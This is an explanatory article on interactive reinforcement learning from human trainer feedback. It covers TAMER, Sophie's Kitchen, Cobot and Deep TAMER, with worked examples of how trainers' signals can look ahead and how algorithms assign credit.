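# Human trainer feedback as a forward-looking value signal in interactive reinforcement learning

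## What would it mean for a trainer's feedback to look ahead?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot) learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A programmer usually writes the rule for the reward, such as one point for each empty can that a cleaning robot picks up. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person called the trainer watches the agent act and supplies some or all of the reward by signalling approval or disapproval with a key press, a mouse click or speech. People have trained agents this way to play Tetris, cook in a simulated kitchen and take part in a text-based online community.

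The trainer does not need to be able to program or perform the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of flying a simulated helicopter. Most people could not demonstrate this task, but they could still judge whether it was going well or badly. In their version of the problem, the agent receives a description of its situation and a choice of actions at each step. It has to learn good behaviour from the positive or negative numbers it occasionally receives from a trainer who understands how its performance will eventually be measured. Knox and Stone deliberately left out a programmed reward because it would already determine which behaviour is best, and they wanted the trainer to have full control.

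Because the trainer has that control, her numbers have no fixed meaning. Knox and Stone's later paper, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), distinguishes the task objective, which is what the trainer wants done, from the learning objective, which is the quantity the agent computes from the feedback and tries to maximise. Suppose a person wants a robot to come to her and rewards every movement in her direction. The robot has no access to her wish and can only maximise something like the sum of her signals, which it may do very well without ever reaching her. The quantity the agent should compute depends on what the trainer means by each signal, and above all on whether her feedback on a step already accounts for where the step leads.

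### States, values and advantages

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of reinforcement learning, sets out the standard vocabulary. A *state*, s, is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an *action*, a, is what the agent does there. A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for choosing: π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The *reward*, R(s, a), is the number that a step earns. The *return*, G, is the total that the agent collects from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

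G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how fast the weights shrink. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for nine tenths as much if it comes one step later, and for about a third as much if it comes ten steps later. At γ = 0, every term but the first vanishes, so the agent considers only the present reward. Knox and Stone call such an agent fully *myopic*. At γ = 1, a reward counts as much as one now, however distant it is. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, call an agent with γ near 1 farsighted. How far ahead an agent looks in time also depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone mention a system with γ = 0.99 in which a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its weight, because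 the system took a step every 5 milliseconds.

Three more quantities rest on the return. The *state value*, V, is the return to expect from a state if the agent follows its policy from there. The *action value*, Q, is the return to expect if the agent first takes some particular action, perhaps one that its policy would not have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage*, A, is the difference between them, that is, how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. With E standing for an expected value:

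V(s) = E[G, starting in s and following π]

Q(s, a) = E[G, starting in s, taking a, then following π]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Nobody has to add up an endless series to find these numbers. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state where the agent lands, s′:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in any state. An agent that knew the optimal action values would not need to plan, because those values already account for future rewards. As OpenAI notes, the best action in any state is the one with the largest Q. But if γ = 0, the second term in the last formula drops out and Q is just the immediate reward.

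### Three senses of "forward-looking"

Suppose a person is teaching a household robot to fetch a cup from the next room. The robot turns towards the door, and she presses a key to signal approval. The robot has no cup yet, so her approval must have something to do with the future, but "forward-looking" could mean at least three things here.

On the most natural reading, she is judging a past action, the turn, by its expected consequences. The door leads to the cup, so turning towards it was good. Knox and Stone built TAMER, their 2009 framework for learning from a trainer, on this idea. They argue that an attentive trainer can assess an action or a short run of actions "considering the long-term effects of each" and respond within moments. The TAMER project page at the University of Texas at Austin puts it more strongly, calling such feedback a "complete judgement on the long-term desirability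 of recent behavior". In the vocabulary above, the trainer is sending something like Q, which is forward-looking feedback in the strict sense.

The trainer may also be comparing the turn with what the robot usually does. If it has spent the morning driving into the sofa, a turn towards the door deserves strong approval, but by the evening, when it turns that way every time, the same movement may get none. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) argues that people do give feedback this way, and introduces COACH, an algorithm designed to learn from it. The natural formula for such feedback is the advantage, which is a difference between two forecasts and so also looks ahead. But comparison doesn't require foresight. A trainer who cared only about the present step could still compare its reward with the agent's usual reward (the advantage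 at γ = 0), and her feedback would then depend on the agent's policy but not on future rewards. Feedback that fades as an agent improves is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the trainer is thinking about consequences.

Finally, the key press may mean "now go through", which is guidance. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, define guidance as informing the agent about future actions and feedback as informing it about past ones. They note that "guidance" is also used more loosely, from the broadest sense, which covers all interactive teaching, to the narrowest, in which the teacher picks out a few of the available actions for the agent to choose among. Corrective feedback, which they also describe, is close to guidance because it supplies the right action, but it does so after the wrong one and so applies to the situation the agent has just left.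 The distinction matters in practice because people use the same signal for both kinds of message. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people used the reward signal to steer an agent's next actions as well as to comment on its last ones. A learner that treats every signal as a comment on the past will credit the wrong action when the trainer meant to guide the next one.

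### A corridor and three trainers

We can work out the differences exactly in a small task, a corridor of three cells numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a goal just beyond cell 3. The agent can move left or right, but a wall stops it from moving left out of cell 1. The step from cell 3 into the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Every other step earns 0, and γ = 0.9.

The optimal policy is to go right everywhere, and we can compute its values by working back from the goal. Moving right from cell 3 is worth 1. Moving right from cell 2 gives no immediate reward but leads to cell 3, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving right from cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving left delays reaching the goal. From cell 3 it leads to cell 2, whose value is 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. From cell 2 or cell 1, the agent ends up in cell 1, so moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.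 Subtracting each cell's value from the values of its moves gives the advantages.

| Cell | Move | Immediate reward | Optimal action value (Q) | Advantage (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1 | left | 0 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 0 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

In this example, three trainers watch the same agent, and each sends the numbers in one of the last three columns. The agent is a myopic learner. It remembers the feedback each move received in each cell and, in any cell, picks the move with the higher number. It has already tried both moves in every cell.

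The trainer who sends the immediate reward teaches the learner to go right in cell 3, where right brought 1 and left brought 0. In cells 1 and 2 both moves brought 0, so the learner has no basis for choosing. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, it needs seven steps on average to get from cell 1 to the goal instead of three. If it breaks ties by going left, it stays against the wall forever. The trainer's signals are correct and describe the task completely, but an agent has to look ahead to use them in cells 1 and 2, and this learner can't.

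The trainer who sends Q gets the agent to the goal by the shortest route, because the move toward the goal has the highest value in each cell (0.81 against 0.729 in cell 1, 0.9 against 0.729 in cell 2, and 1 against 0.81 in cell 3). The trainer who sends the advantage gets the same result, because that move scores 0 and the alternatives score below 0. In both cases the learner's γ is still 0, so it considers only the next signal. It reaches a goal three steps away because the trainer has already accounted for the later steps in that signal.

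The two successful trainers affect the agent differently before it has tried every move. Suppose the agent starts with all its estimates at zero and its first move in cell 1 is left. The Q trainer sends 0.729, which is a fair value for that move, but the agent now prefers left to the untried right move, still estimated at 0, and never leaves the wall unless something makes it explore. The advantage trainer sends −0.081, so the agent tries right next. Accurate forward-looking feedback can therefore mislead an inexperienced agent if even poor moves receive positive values.

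This learner only compares two moves in the same cell, so the exact sizes of the numbers hardly matter. A trainer who pressed +1 for every step to the right and −1 for every step to the left would train it equally well. She might have worked out the discounted future rewards in her head, or she might just know the way and approve of moves that follow it. When a myopic agent learns successfully from a person, we can therefore conclude that the person's feedback ranked the actions in roughly the right order, but not that she was estimating Q.

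The advantages in the table's last column also depend on what the agent does later, and they are calculated for an agent that already goes right everywhere. For an agent that moves left or right at random with equal probability, the advantage of moving right is about +0.04 in cell 1, +0.14 in cell 2 and +0.26 in cell 3, where the table has zeros. For an agent that always goes left, the advantage of moving right is +1 in cell 3 but zero in cells 1 and 2, because the agent turns back after that one step. A trainer who forecasts from the agent's current behaviour will therefore send different signals for the same move than a trainer who forecasts from the behaviour she hopes to teach, although both are looking ahead.

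Guidance does not fit anywhere in the table. Suppose the agent has just stepped left from cell 3 to cell 2, and the trainer sends +1 to urge it back to the right. The myopic learner assigns that +1 to "left from cell 3", the move she wanted it to undo.

### Who should do the looking ahead?

A trainer who sends only the immediate reward would succeed with a learner that uses γ = 0.9 and updates each estimate from the reward plus the discounted value of the next cell. The first time this learner reaches the goal, it learns that moving right from cell 3 is worth 1. On the second trip it learns that moving right from cell 2 is worth 0.9, and on the third that moving right from cell 1 is worth 0.81. These are the same values the trainer would otherwise have to forecast.

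The immediate-reward trainer has much less to do, though, because she gives feedback only at the goal, while the other trainers must judge every move in every cell. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) consider this need to micromanage the main drawback of myopic learning. They add that algorithms that pursue long-term reward require less work from the trainer when they succeed, but are harder to design. Knox and Stone explain that myopic learning is simpler because, with γ = 0, the feedback on an action is already the value of that action. The algorithm only has to predict the trainer's signals from past examples, which is ordinary supervised learning and a much better understood problem.

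A farsighted agent also has an advantage over a myopic one. Knox and Stone observe that at γ = 1 a trainer could convey the goal itself, for instance by giving −1 for every step that does not reach it and 0 for the step that does. An agent that knows the layout could then find a better route than the trainer had in mind, or a new route when something blocks the old one. If the corridor's goal moves to the far left, the planning agent needs only the goal's new location, while the myopic learner needs new feedback in every cell.

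In the corridor, the agent does not need to look ahead if the trainer has already done so. Looking ahead a second time can do harm. An agent with γ = 0.9 that treated the Q trainer's signals as rewards would collect more reward by moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 than by finishing. Designers were already leaning towards short horizons before anyone asked whether the agent must look ahead when the trainer has. Knox and Stone report that γ rarely falls below 0.9 when a program provides the reward, while most of the earlier systems that learned from a watching person used values between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER used 0.

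Designers aren't told which column of the table describes a real trainer, and some trainers may adapt to the agent they are training. Knox and Stone think designers should choose a discount factor that suits the feedback people actually give, rather than count on people to adjust their feedback to the discount factor. They accept that instruction and practice can change how a person trains, but suspect that some appealing algorithms will remain incompatible with human trainers.

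## What do people reward when they train an agent?

The three trainers in the corridor each followed a fixed rule. A designer who works with real people has to find out what rule they follow, if any. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tried to do this with a computer game called *Sophie's Kitchen*, in which the player trains a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake.

Sophie starts at a shelf that holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray. It can turn left or right to reach the table or the oven, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To finish, it must get the flour and eggs into the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a reward of −1 and send the agent back to the start. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, each with two to seven available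 actions.

Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each action value and adjusts it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which is the latest reward, r, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α, here 0.3, sets how much of that gap each update closes. The discount factor was 0.75, so Sophie gave some weight to future rewards but little to distant ones. One workable recipe takes 28 actions, and over that many steps a reward for the finished cake would shrink to about 0.04% of its size. The trainer's signals along the way therefore mattered a good deal.

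While Sophie worked, the trainer could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. The trainer could also click on an object while sending a reward to show that it was about that object. The learning algorithm ignored the click and treated the reward like any other. Thomaz and colleagues included the option only to learn what people were trying to communicate.

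Eighteen people played for as long as they thought necessary and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone. On average, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7. All but one succeeded, although a software error interrupted four sessions. Some analyses cover only the 13 people who finished.

### Pointing at the bowl

The instructions described every message as feedback and told players that they could not tell Sophie, the agent, what to do. Players who followed these instructions would have attached a reward to an object only if Sophie had just used it. But 8 of the 18 players attached fewer than half of their object rewards to such objects. In interviews, many players said they had clicked on an object to show Sophie what to use next or what to leave alone. Others said they had never understood what an object reward meant to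 the agent, so confusion may explain some of the mismatch.

Thomaz and colleagues therefore looked for rewards that only guidance could explain. They found that 15 of the 18 players had given rewards to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. If the bowl is empty and on the shelf, Sophie either has not touched it or has put it back without using it, so the agent has done nothing with it that deserves praise, whether the trainer judges by immediate or distant results. But Sophie will need the bowl soon, so a positive reward makes sense if it means "pick this up".

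They argue that an empty tray on the shelf belongs to no sensible recipe except as the starting point. This is a little too strong, because the tray can stay there while Sophie deals with the flour, eggs and spoon. A player who rewarded the tray just after Sophie turned back towards the shelf might have been praising the turn, which would be forward-looking feedback on a past action. But that would be an odd way to praise a turn, and the interviews better support the view that the reward was guidance.

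It is harder to say how much of people's ordinary feedback is guidance. Clicking on an object is much like pointing at it, so the interface may have encouraged players to use rewards as guidance. When players gave a reward without clicking on an object, there is no record of which action they had in mind. Players also used object rewards less in the last quarter of training than in the first, as they noticed that these rewards had no special effect.

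### Which action gets the credit?

Suppose Sophie has just picked up the eggs and put them back on the shelf. The trainer, who wants Sophie to start with the bowl, clicks on it and sends +1. If all the value estimates are still zero, and ignoring the game's small penalty for each step, the algorithm raises the value of "put the eggs down" to 0.3. "Pick up the bowl" stays at zero. The next time Sophie picks up the eggs, that action gains value too (0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07), because it leads to a state where a rewarded action is available. The trainer's request for the bowl has therefore begun to teach the agent to pick up the eggs and put them down again.

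If the trainer had waited until Sophie picked up the bowl before sending the same +1, the credit would have gone to the right action. The +1 would then have been forward-looking feedback, since picking up the bowl is useful only because it leads to the cake. The trainer has the same plan in mind whether she sends the reward before or after the action. Guidance is therefore good evidence that people think ahead while they train and know which actions lead to the goal. But it doesn't show that they use this knowledge to grade what the agent has already done. Someone could point to every next step and still grade past steps only on their immediate results, or hardly grade them at all.

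The game also passed only the latest reward to the algorithm when several arrived during one step. If a player criticized the last action and then quickly used a positive reward to suggest a better one, the algorithm would have received only the positive reward and credited it to the action she disliked.

One remedy is to give guidance its own channel, as Thomaz (2006) did in the doctoral thesis *Socially guided machine learning*. In the new version of the game, Sophie paused 1.5 seconds before each action. If the trainer right-clicked an object during the pause, the agent chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose by its estimated values, as before. Feedback came after the action and changed the estimates in the usual way, while guidance affected only the choice of action. Thomaz compared 11 people who trained Sophie using both channels with 17 who could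 give only feedback.

| Average per trainer | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% fewer |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 | 55% fewer |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% fewer |
| Failures before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 41% fewer |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 50% fewer |

Sophie also spent more of its time in states on a reasonably direct route to a cake (72% compared with 60%). The groups were small, but the differences were large, and each was statistically significant.

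The new channel gave the agent information it had not had before, and it may also have kept guidance out of the feedback. The experiment can't separate these effects, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from no longer mistaking guidance for feedback. Thomaz's own sessions as an expert trainer suggest that the extra information matters a lot by itself. Thomaz taught 20 agents a simplified version of the task, ten with guidance and ten without, and gave feedback by the same strict rule in both conditions. Neither group's feedback contained stray guidance, and the agents with guidance still needed 39% fewer actions. For ordinary trainers, cleaner feedback may have added to the gain, but nobody measured how much.

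Trainers sometimes judge an action the agent seems about to take, which is not quite the same as giving guidance. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) gives the example of an adult who shouts at a child walking towards a dangerous street. The adult is objecting to what the child seems about to do, since the steps taken so far have done no harm. Knox and colleagues noticed the same tendency in people who trained TAMER agents, and they redesigned the system for a robot called Nexi. The robot names its next action aloud while it performs the current one, and the trainer has a positive and a negative button for each of the two actions. The system credits feedback on the announced action to the state where the robot expects to perform it. In principle, a robot could then learn to avoid a damaging action without ever taking it. The system was a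 prototype and had not yet been compared with ordinary TAMER.

### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8% of the rewards that Sophie's trainers gave were positive. Most trainers already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation, which was that Sophie earned more praise as she improved.

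They suggested that players might be encouraging Sophie as they would a human pupil, and some players did say they thought it would learn better from praise. Players might also have given up on negative rewards because nothing seemed to happen when they sent one. After a negative reward, a Q-learning agent lowers a value estimate and carries on, so it can easily seem to have ignored the player.

Later versions of the game gave some support to both explanations. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article *Teachable robots*, reports that positive and negative rewards evened out once players could direct a reward at Sophie itself, separately from the task. When the agent responded to criticism by undoing its last action when possible, players felt less ignored and it learned faster. If a separate outlet for encouragement restored the balance, then some of the earlier praise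 was encouragement rather than an assessment of the action it followed or a forecast of that action's consequences.

There is more recent evidence that the bias occurs even when the agent cannot improve. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, which could not change in response to feedback. Half the recordings showed successes or near successes, and half showed clear failures. Viewers gave on average 2.65 positive signals for every negative one when the robot had a cute face on its screen, and 1.71 when it had a plainer one. The difference between the faces was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.061). Some viewers encouraged the robot, and one said it was "trying his best".

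Trainers who mostly give praise may still be giving forward-looking feedback. The corridor trainer who sent action values gave positive numbers even for moves in the wrong direction, because the agent could still reach the goal afterward. Counting positive and negative signals therefore can't distinguish this trainer from one who is being kind. The difference matters for design because constant praise can lead a far-sighted agent to keep going in circles instead of finishing.

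### How trainers adapt to the learner

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected players to tire of giving feedback. It averaged 0.77 over whole sessions. Players said they started giving more feedback once they realised it was working, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Many said Sophie improved in sudden jumps. This fairly describes how Q-learning looks from outside, because much of what the agent has learned becomes visible only when it starts a new attempt.

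Their explanation is that players adjusted their training as they formed a picture of how Sophie learned. The interviews support this, but a simpler explanation could be that people prefer giving praise and a better agent gives them more to praise. The rate would then rise without any change in how they think about the learner. MacQuarrie describes a later experiment that gives more direct evidence of adaptation. Sophie looked back and forth between objects for longer when it was less certain what to do, and players gave more guidance then and less when it seemed sure.

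The expectation that feedback would decline came from Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. As Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*, the agent chose one of nine actions every few minutes, such as staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two users, or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which people chime in to agree with a phrase. Anyone present could reward or punish it by typing a command, and Cobot also counted hugs and spanks as weaker signals. It learned each user's preferences separately, then combined those of whoever was in the room.

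Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions, and only 3,171 of them, about 5%, received any feedback. The feedback came from 254 users, 218 of whom responded 20 times or fewer. Credit assignment was a problem here too. Cobot also answered people who spoke to it, and when a user rewarded one of these replies, the algorithm credited whichever of the nine actions Cobot had taken last.

Cobot learned the preferences of its keenest trainers even though its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. One of these trainers, User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls, and Cobot's learned policy for this user chose them 99% of the time. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot learned to choose those 38% of the time, against 11% by chance. Both users gave less feedback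 as the months went by. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) conclude in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding behaviour they now expect, or to punish an occasional mistake. They also say that LambdaMOO's users prize novelty and may later be irritated by a feature they enjoy at first, and boredom of that kind would produce much the same feedback record as satisfaction.

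The two studies don't really contradict each other. Sophie's trainers were paid, watched every action and stayed for one session, while Cobot's were volunteers chatting with friends in a busy room. Falling feedback may be more a feature of long, unpaid training than of human teaching in general. Where it happens, it causes problems for any learner that counts silence as zero reward. As Cobot got better at choosing User M's favourite action, that action would receive less and less reward, and the learner would lower its estimate of the action's value even though it had satisfied User M.

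## How does TAMER learn without weighing the future?

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, avoids Cobot's trouble with silent users in the simplest way: when the trainer sends nothing, the agent learns nothing. Knox and Stone reason that a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have finished because she likes what she sees, so they leave the action unrated. (Not every version does this. In the pseudocode for Knox and Stone's later variant, an action that draws no feedback enters the training data with a label of 0.)

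When the trainer sends a signal, the agent uses it to improve a model that predicts her feedback, then picks the action the model rates highest, without adding up future feedback. Knox and Stone (2008), who introduced the method in *TAMER*, justify this by assuming that the trainer is "already taking each action's long-term implications into account". By 2012, Knox and colleagues were describing each reward as "a complete judgment on the quality of recent actions". If so, the agent doesn't need to estimate the long-term effects of its actions itself.

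### One turn of the loop

The first task was Tetris, the computer game in which the player stacks falling pieces so as to fill, and thereby clear, whole rows. TAMER's Tetris agent chooses where each piece will land, not each nudge left or right, so the trainer has time to rate every choice. On each turn the agent does the following:

1. It collects the feedback, h, that has arrived since the last turn.
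2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the feedback it had predicted for the action and adjusts the model.
3. It observes the new state and predicts the feedback for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

In symbols, the last step is

a = argmax R̂_H(s, a)

where R_H is the trainer's feedback as a function of state and action, the hat marks the agent's estimate of it, and "argmax" means the action that makes the expression largest. The adjustment in step 2 reduces the squared error of the prediction:

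L = ½[h − R̂_H(s, a)]²

The Tetris model is a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the column heights and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). Each update changes a feature's weight by the step size times the error times the feature. Suppose all weights start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the agent drops a piece that creates two holes and changes nothing else. The trainer sends −1. The model predicted 0, so the error is −1 − 0 = −1, and the weight on holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. After this single key press, the model predicts disapproval for any placement that makes a hole, anywhere on the board. This generalization is a large part of why people can train such agents in a few games.

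To compute these features, the agent works out what the board would look like just after each possible placement. It looks one step ahead only to describe the action, and it assigns no value to what might follow.

The feedback model has to cover actions as well as states. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) report in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that a model based on the state alone produced no appreciable learning. They point out that a trainer would then have to rank all the states correctly, whereas with actions in the model she only has to make the best action rank highest in each state.

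TAMER usually has no separate exploration mechanism. If the trainer dislikes an action, she punishes it until its predicted feedback falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their experiments, though they note that the agent needs another way to explore if the trainer doesn't know the value of some actions. This method also depends on the trainer's willingness to give negative feedback, because bad moves have to score below zero, or at least below whatever the model predicts for untried moves. The corridor trainer who sent action values would have left a TAMER agent stuck at the wall, so the "complete judgment" that TAMER needs cannot be a literal action value.

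### Why prediction is enough

With γ = 0, an action's value is just its immediate reward, which for a TAMER agent is the predicted feedback:

Q(s, a) = R̂_H(s, a) + 0 × E[V(s′)] = R̂_H(s, a)

A TAMER agent uses its model of the trainer's feedback as its action-value function, so once it has learned to predict that feedback, it has no further values to compute.

Because a TAMER agent doesn't weigh the future, it can treat each rated action as a labelled example, as in supervised learning, where a program might learn to recognise cats from photographs that people have marked "cat" or "not cat". The agent adjusts its estimate towards the number a person sent. Sophie, the Q-learning agent in the kitchen game, instead adjusted each estimate towards a target that contained another of its own estimates, so the target shifted as the agent learned and an error in one estimate could spread to others.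 A TAMER agent also doesn't need to reproduce the labels exactly. With a small step size and only a few games of training, the model's predictions may stay far from the trainer's numbers, but the agent will still behave correctly if the predictions rank the actions correctly.

However, the labels can change over time. Knox and Stone expected trainers to demand more as the agent improved, so they recommended models that learn incrementally and can adapt to these changes. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for learning from real-time feedback, handles changing standards by converting ratings given within a short period into comparisons between pairs of behaviours.

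TAMER's agent maximises predicted human feedback and never uses the task's programmed reward. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classes it as "reward replacement". Knox and colleagues had argued against adding the two signals together. In their view, an agent learning from a programmed reward has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit, while a trainer giving feedback has mostly done this already, and combining the signals would lose that advantage.

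### Sharing out a late signal

People take time to react, so in a fast task the agent may have taken more actions by the time a trainer's signal arrives. Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone's agent acted about every 150 milliseconds in this task, too fast for a trainer to rate each action separately.

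TAMER accounts for the trainer's delay in giving feedback by assuming that each signal is about a single recent action and estimating the probability that each candidate is that action. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the delay. An action's share of the credit is the probability, under this distribution, that the trainer was responding to something that happened while the agent was performing it.

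If a signal arrives at 1.0 second and its delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the trainer was reacting to something in the 0.6-second window between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. If the agent started at time 0 and each step lasts 0.3 seconds, each step's share of that window is as follows.

| Step | Interval (seconds) | Overlap with the window (seconds) | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
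| 1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The shares add up to 1. The fourth step gets none, although it was under way when the signal arrived, because people cannot see, judge and press a key in under a fifth of a second. Knox and Stone based this minimum, and a more realistic humped curve they also propose, on William Hockley's 1984 measurements of how quickly people respond in visual search tasks.

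With shares c₁, c₂ and so on, the 2009 version of TAMER compares the signal with the weighted sum of the predictions for all the candidate actions:

L = ½[h − Σ cⱼ R̂_H(sⱼ, aⱼ)]²

Knox and Stone admit that a signal will sometimes be about more than one action, but they expect this to do little harm because TAMER already spreads the credit over several recent actions.

The procedure corrects only for the trainer's reaction time. Suppose a trainer watching a game of checkers approves of a move because she sees that it will win a piece ten moves later. If she signals within a second, TAMER credits the right move. If she waits until the capture, TAMER credits the agent's most recent moves and has no way of passing that credit back to the move that set up the capture. A Q-learning agent would pass it back gradually, over many games. Knox and Stone recognised this limitation and listed tasks with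 delayed results, or with behaviour temporarily hidden from the trainer, as a problem for future work.

### Five behaviours for one robot

The robot Nexi, described in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013), illustrates what a trained TAMER agent has and hasn't learned. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and it chose among these using only the distance and angle to an object that the trainer could move around the room. The trainer sent +1 or −1 with a handheld remote. Moving forward or staying still lasted 1.5 seconds and a turn lasted 2.5 seconds, so with the same 0.2-to-0.8-second delay as above, a signal could apply to two actions at most.

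The reward model predicted the feedback for an action by averaging the ratings that action had received when the object was in the most similar positions. It used more ratings as data accumulated (the five nearest out of 30, for example). It also shrank each rating towards zero the further away its position was, so that an early punishment in one position would not make the robot avoid that action everywhere.

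Knox did all the training, and taught five behaviours with the same algorithm by changing only the feedback and the way the object moved.

| Behaviour | What the robot should do | Active training (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach it and stop just in front | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach, but stop about 2 feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 |
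| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if repelled when the object is behind it, otherwise stay still | 7.3 |

The training times are a poor guide to which behaviours are harder, because Knox taught "go to" first and had half a day more practice, a better training strategy and a new alarm by the time of the other four. The alarm addressed the most common cause of failed sessions, which was the object leaving the range of the motion-capture cameras. When that happened, the robot kept acting on the object's last known position while Knox rated what was actually happening, so the ratings were assigned to the wrong state. The robot also took a moment to start moving visibly after each change of action, which caused a similar mismatch. Knox and colleagues therefore made the steps long enough for the trainer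 to see each action before the next began. Both problems come from failing to match a judgement to the event it concerns, so even a trainer with perfect foresight would have had them.

The model the robot learned for "go to" predicts approval for turning left when the object is to the left, moving forward when it is straight ahead, and staying still when it is close. It does not represent being next to the object as the purpose of these moves. If someone put a chair in the way, the model would still predict approval for driving forward, because its only inputs are the object's distance and angle.

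This is what Knox and Stone mean when they write that a myopic reward model can encode a policy but not the general goals of a task. It is also why the trainer has to micromanage. Generalisation reduces her work, because a rating in one position also informs the robot's choices in similar ones, but she still has to convey the correct move for every kind of situation.

### Deep TAMER

A lookup over two numbers or a weighted sum of a few dozen won't work when the agent sees only a screen. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) adapts the method to the Atari game *Bowling*, where the state is the two latest screen images, or 51,200 pixel values. It keeps the rule for choosing actions, including γ = 0, but changes how the model learns.

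Deep TAMER uses a deep neural network as the model. Because human feedback is scarce, the image-processing part was first trained without any. It learned to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the screens. This part was then kept unchanged, so the trainer's signals only had to shape a much smaller network that turns the 100 numbers into a prediction for each action.

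They also changed the loss, so that every recent action is compared with the signal separately:

L = c[R̂_H(s, a) − h]²

For the +1 signal in the worked example, TAMER's loss would allow predictions of 0, 2 and 0 for the first three steps, because the loss depends only on the weighted sum, and the second step's weight of one half makes that sum 1. Deep TAMER's loss pulls each of the three predictions towards 1, the second most strongly. Warnell and colleagues think this is closer to what trainers mean, since trainers are rating individual actions.

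Finally, the agent stores every signal with the actions it might refer to and repeatedly learns from random samples of them, whereas TAMER learned from each action only once. In *Bowling*, a signal arrived about every 25 steps, but the agent learned from stored feedback every 10 steps, so most of its updates came from old signals. With these changes, people could train the agent to bowl competently in 15 minutes.

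Trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell before responding, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. This is awkward for the theory behind TAMER, which relies on trainers to foresee an action's consequences, because they were judging an outcome they had already seen. The agent could still learn because Warnell and colleagues had assumed a feedback delay of anything up to 4 seconds. Agents did worse with the humped curve from the original work, which puts less than 1% of its weight on delays beyond 2 seconds. The longer window, meant to allow for reaction time, had partly replaced the trainer's foresight. That works when a ball takes a few seconds to reach the pins, but not in checkers, where a move's consequences can take much longer to appear.

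### How much TAMER's success says about foresight

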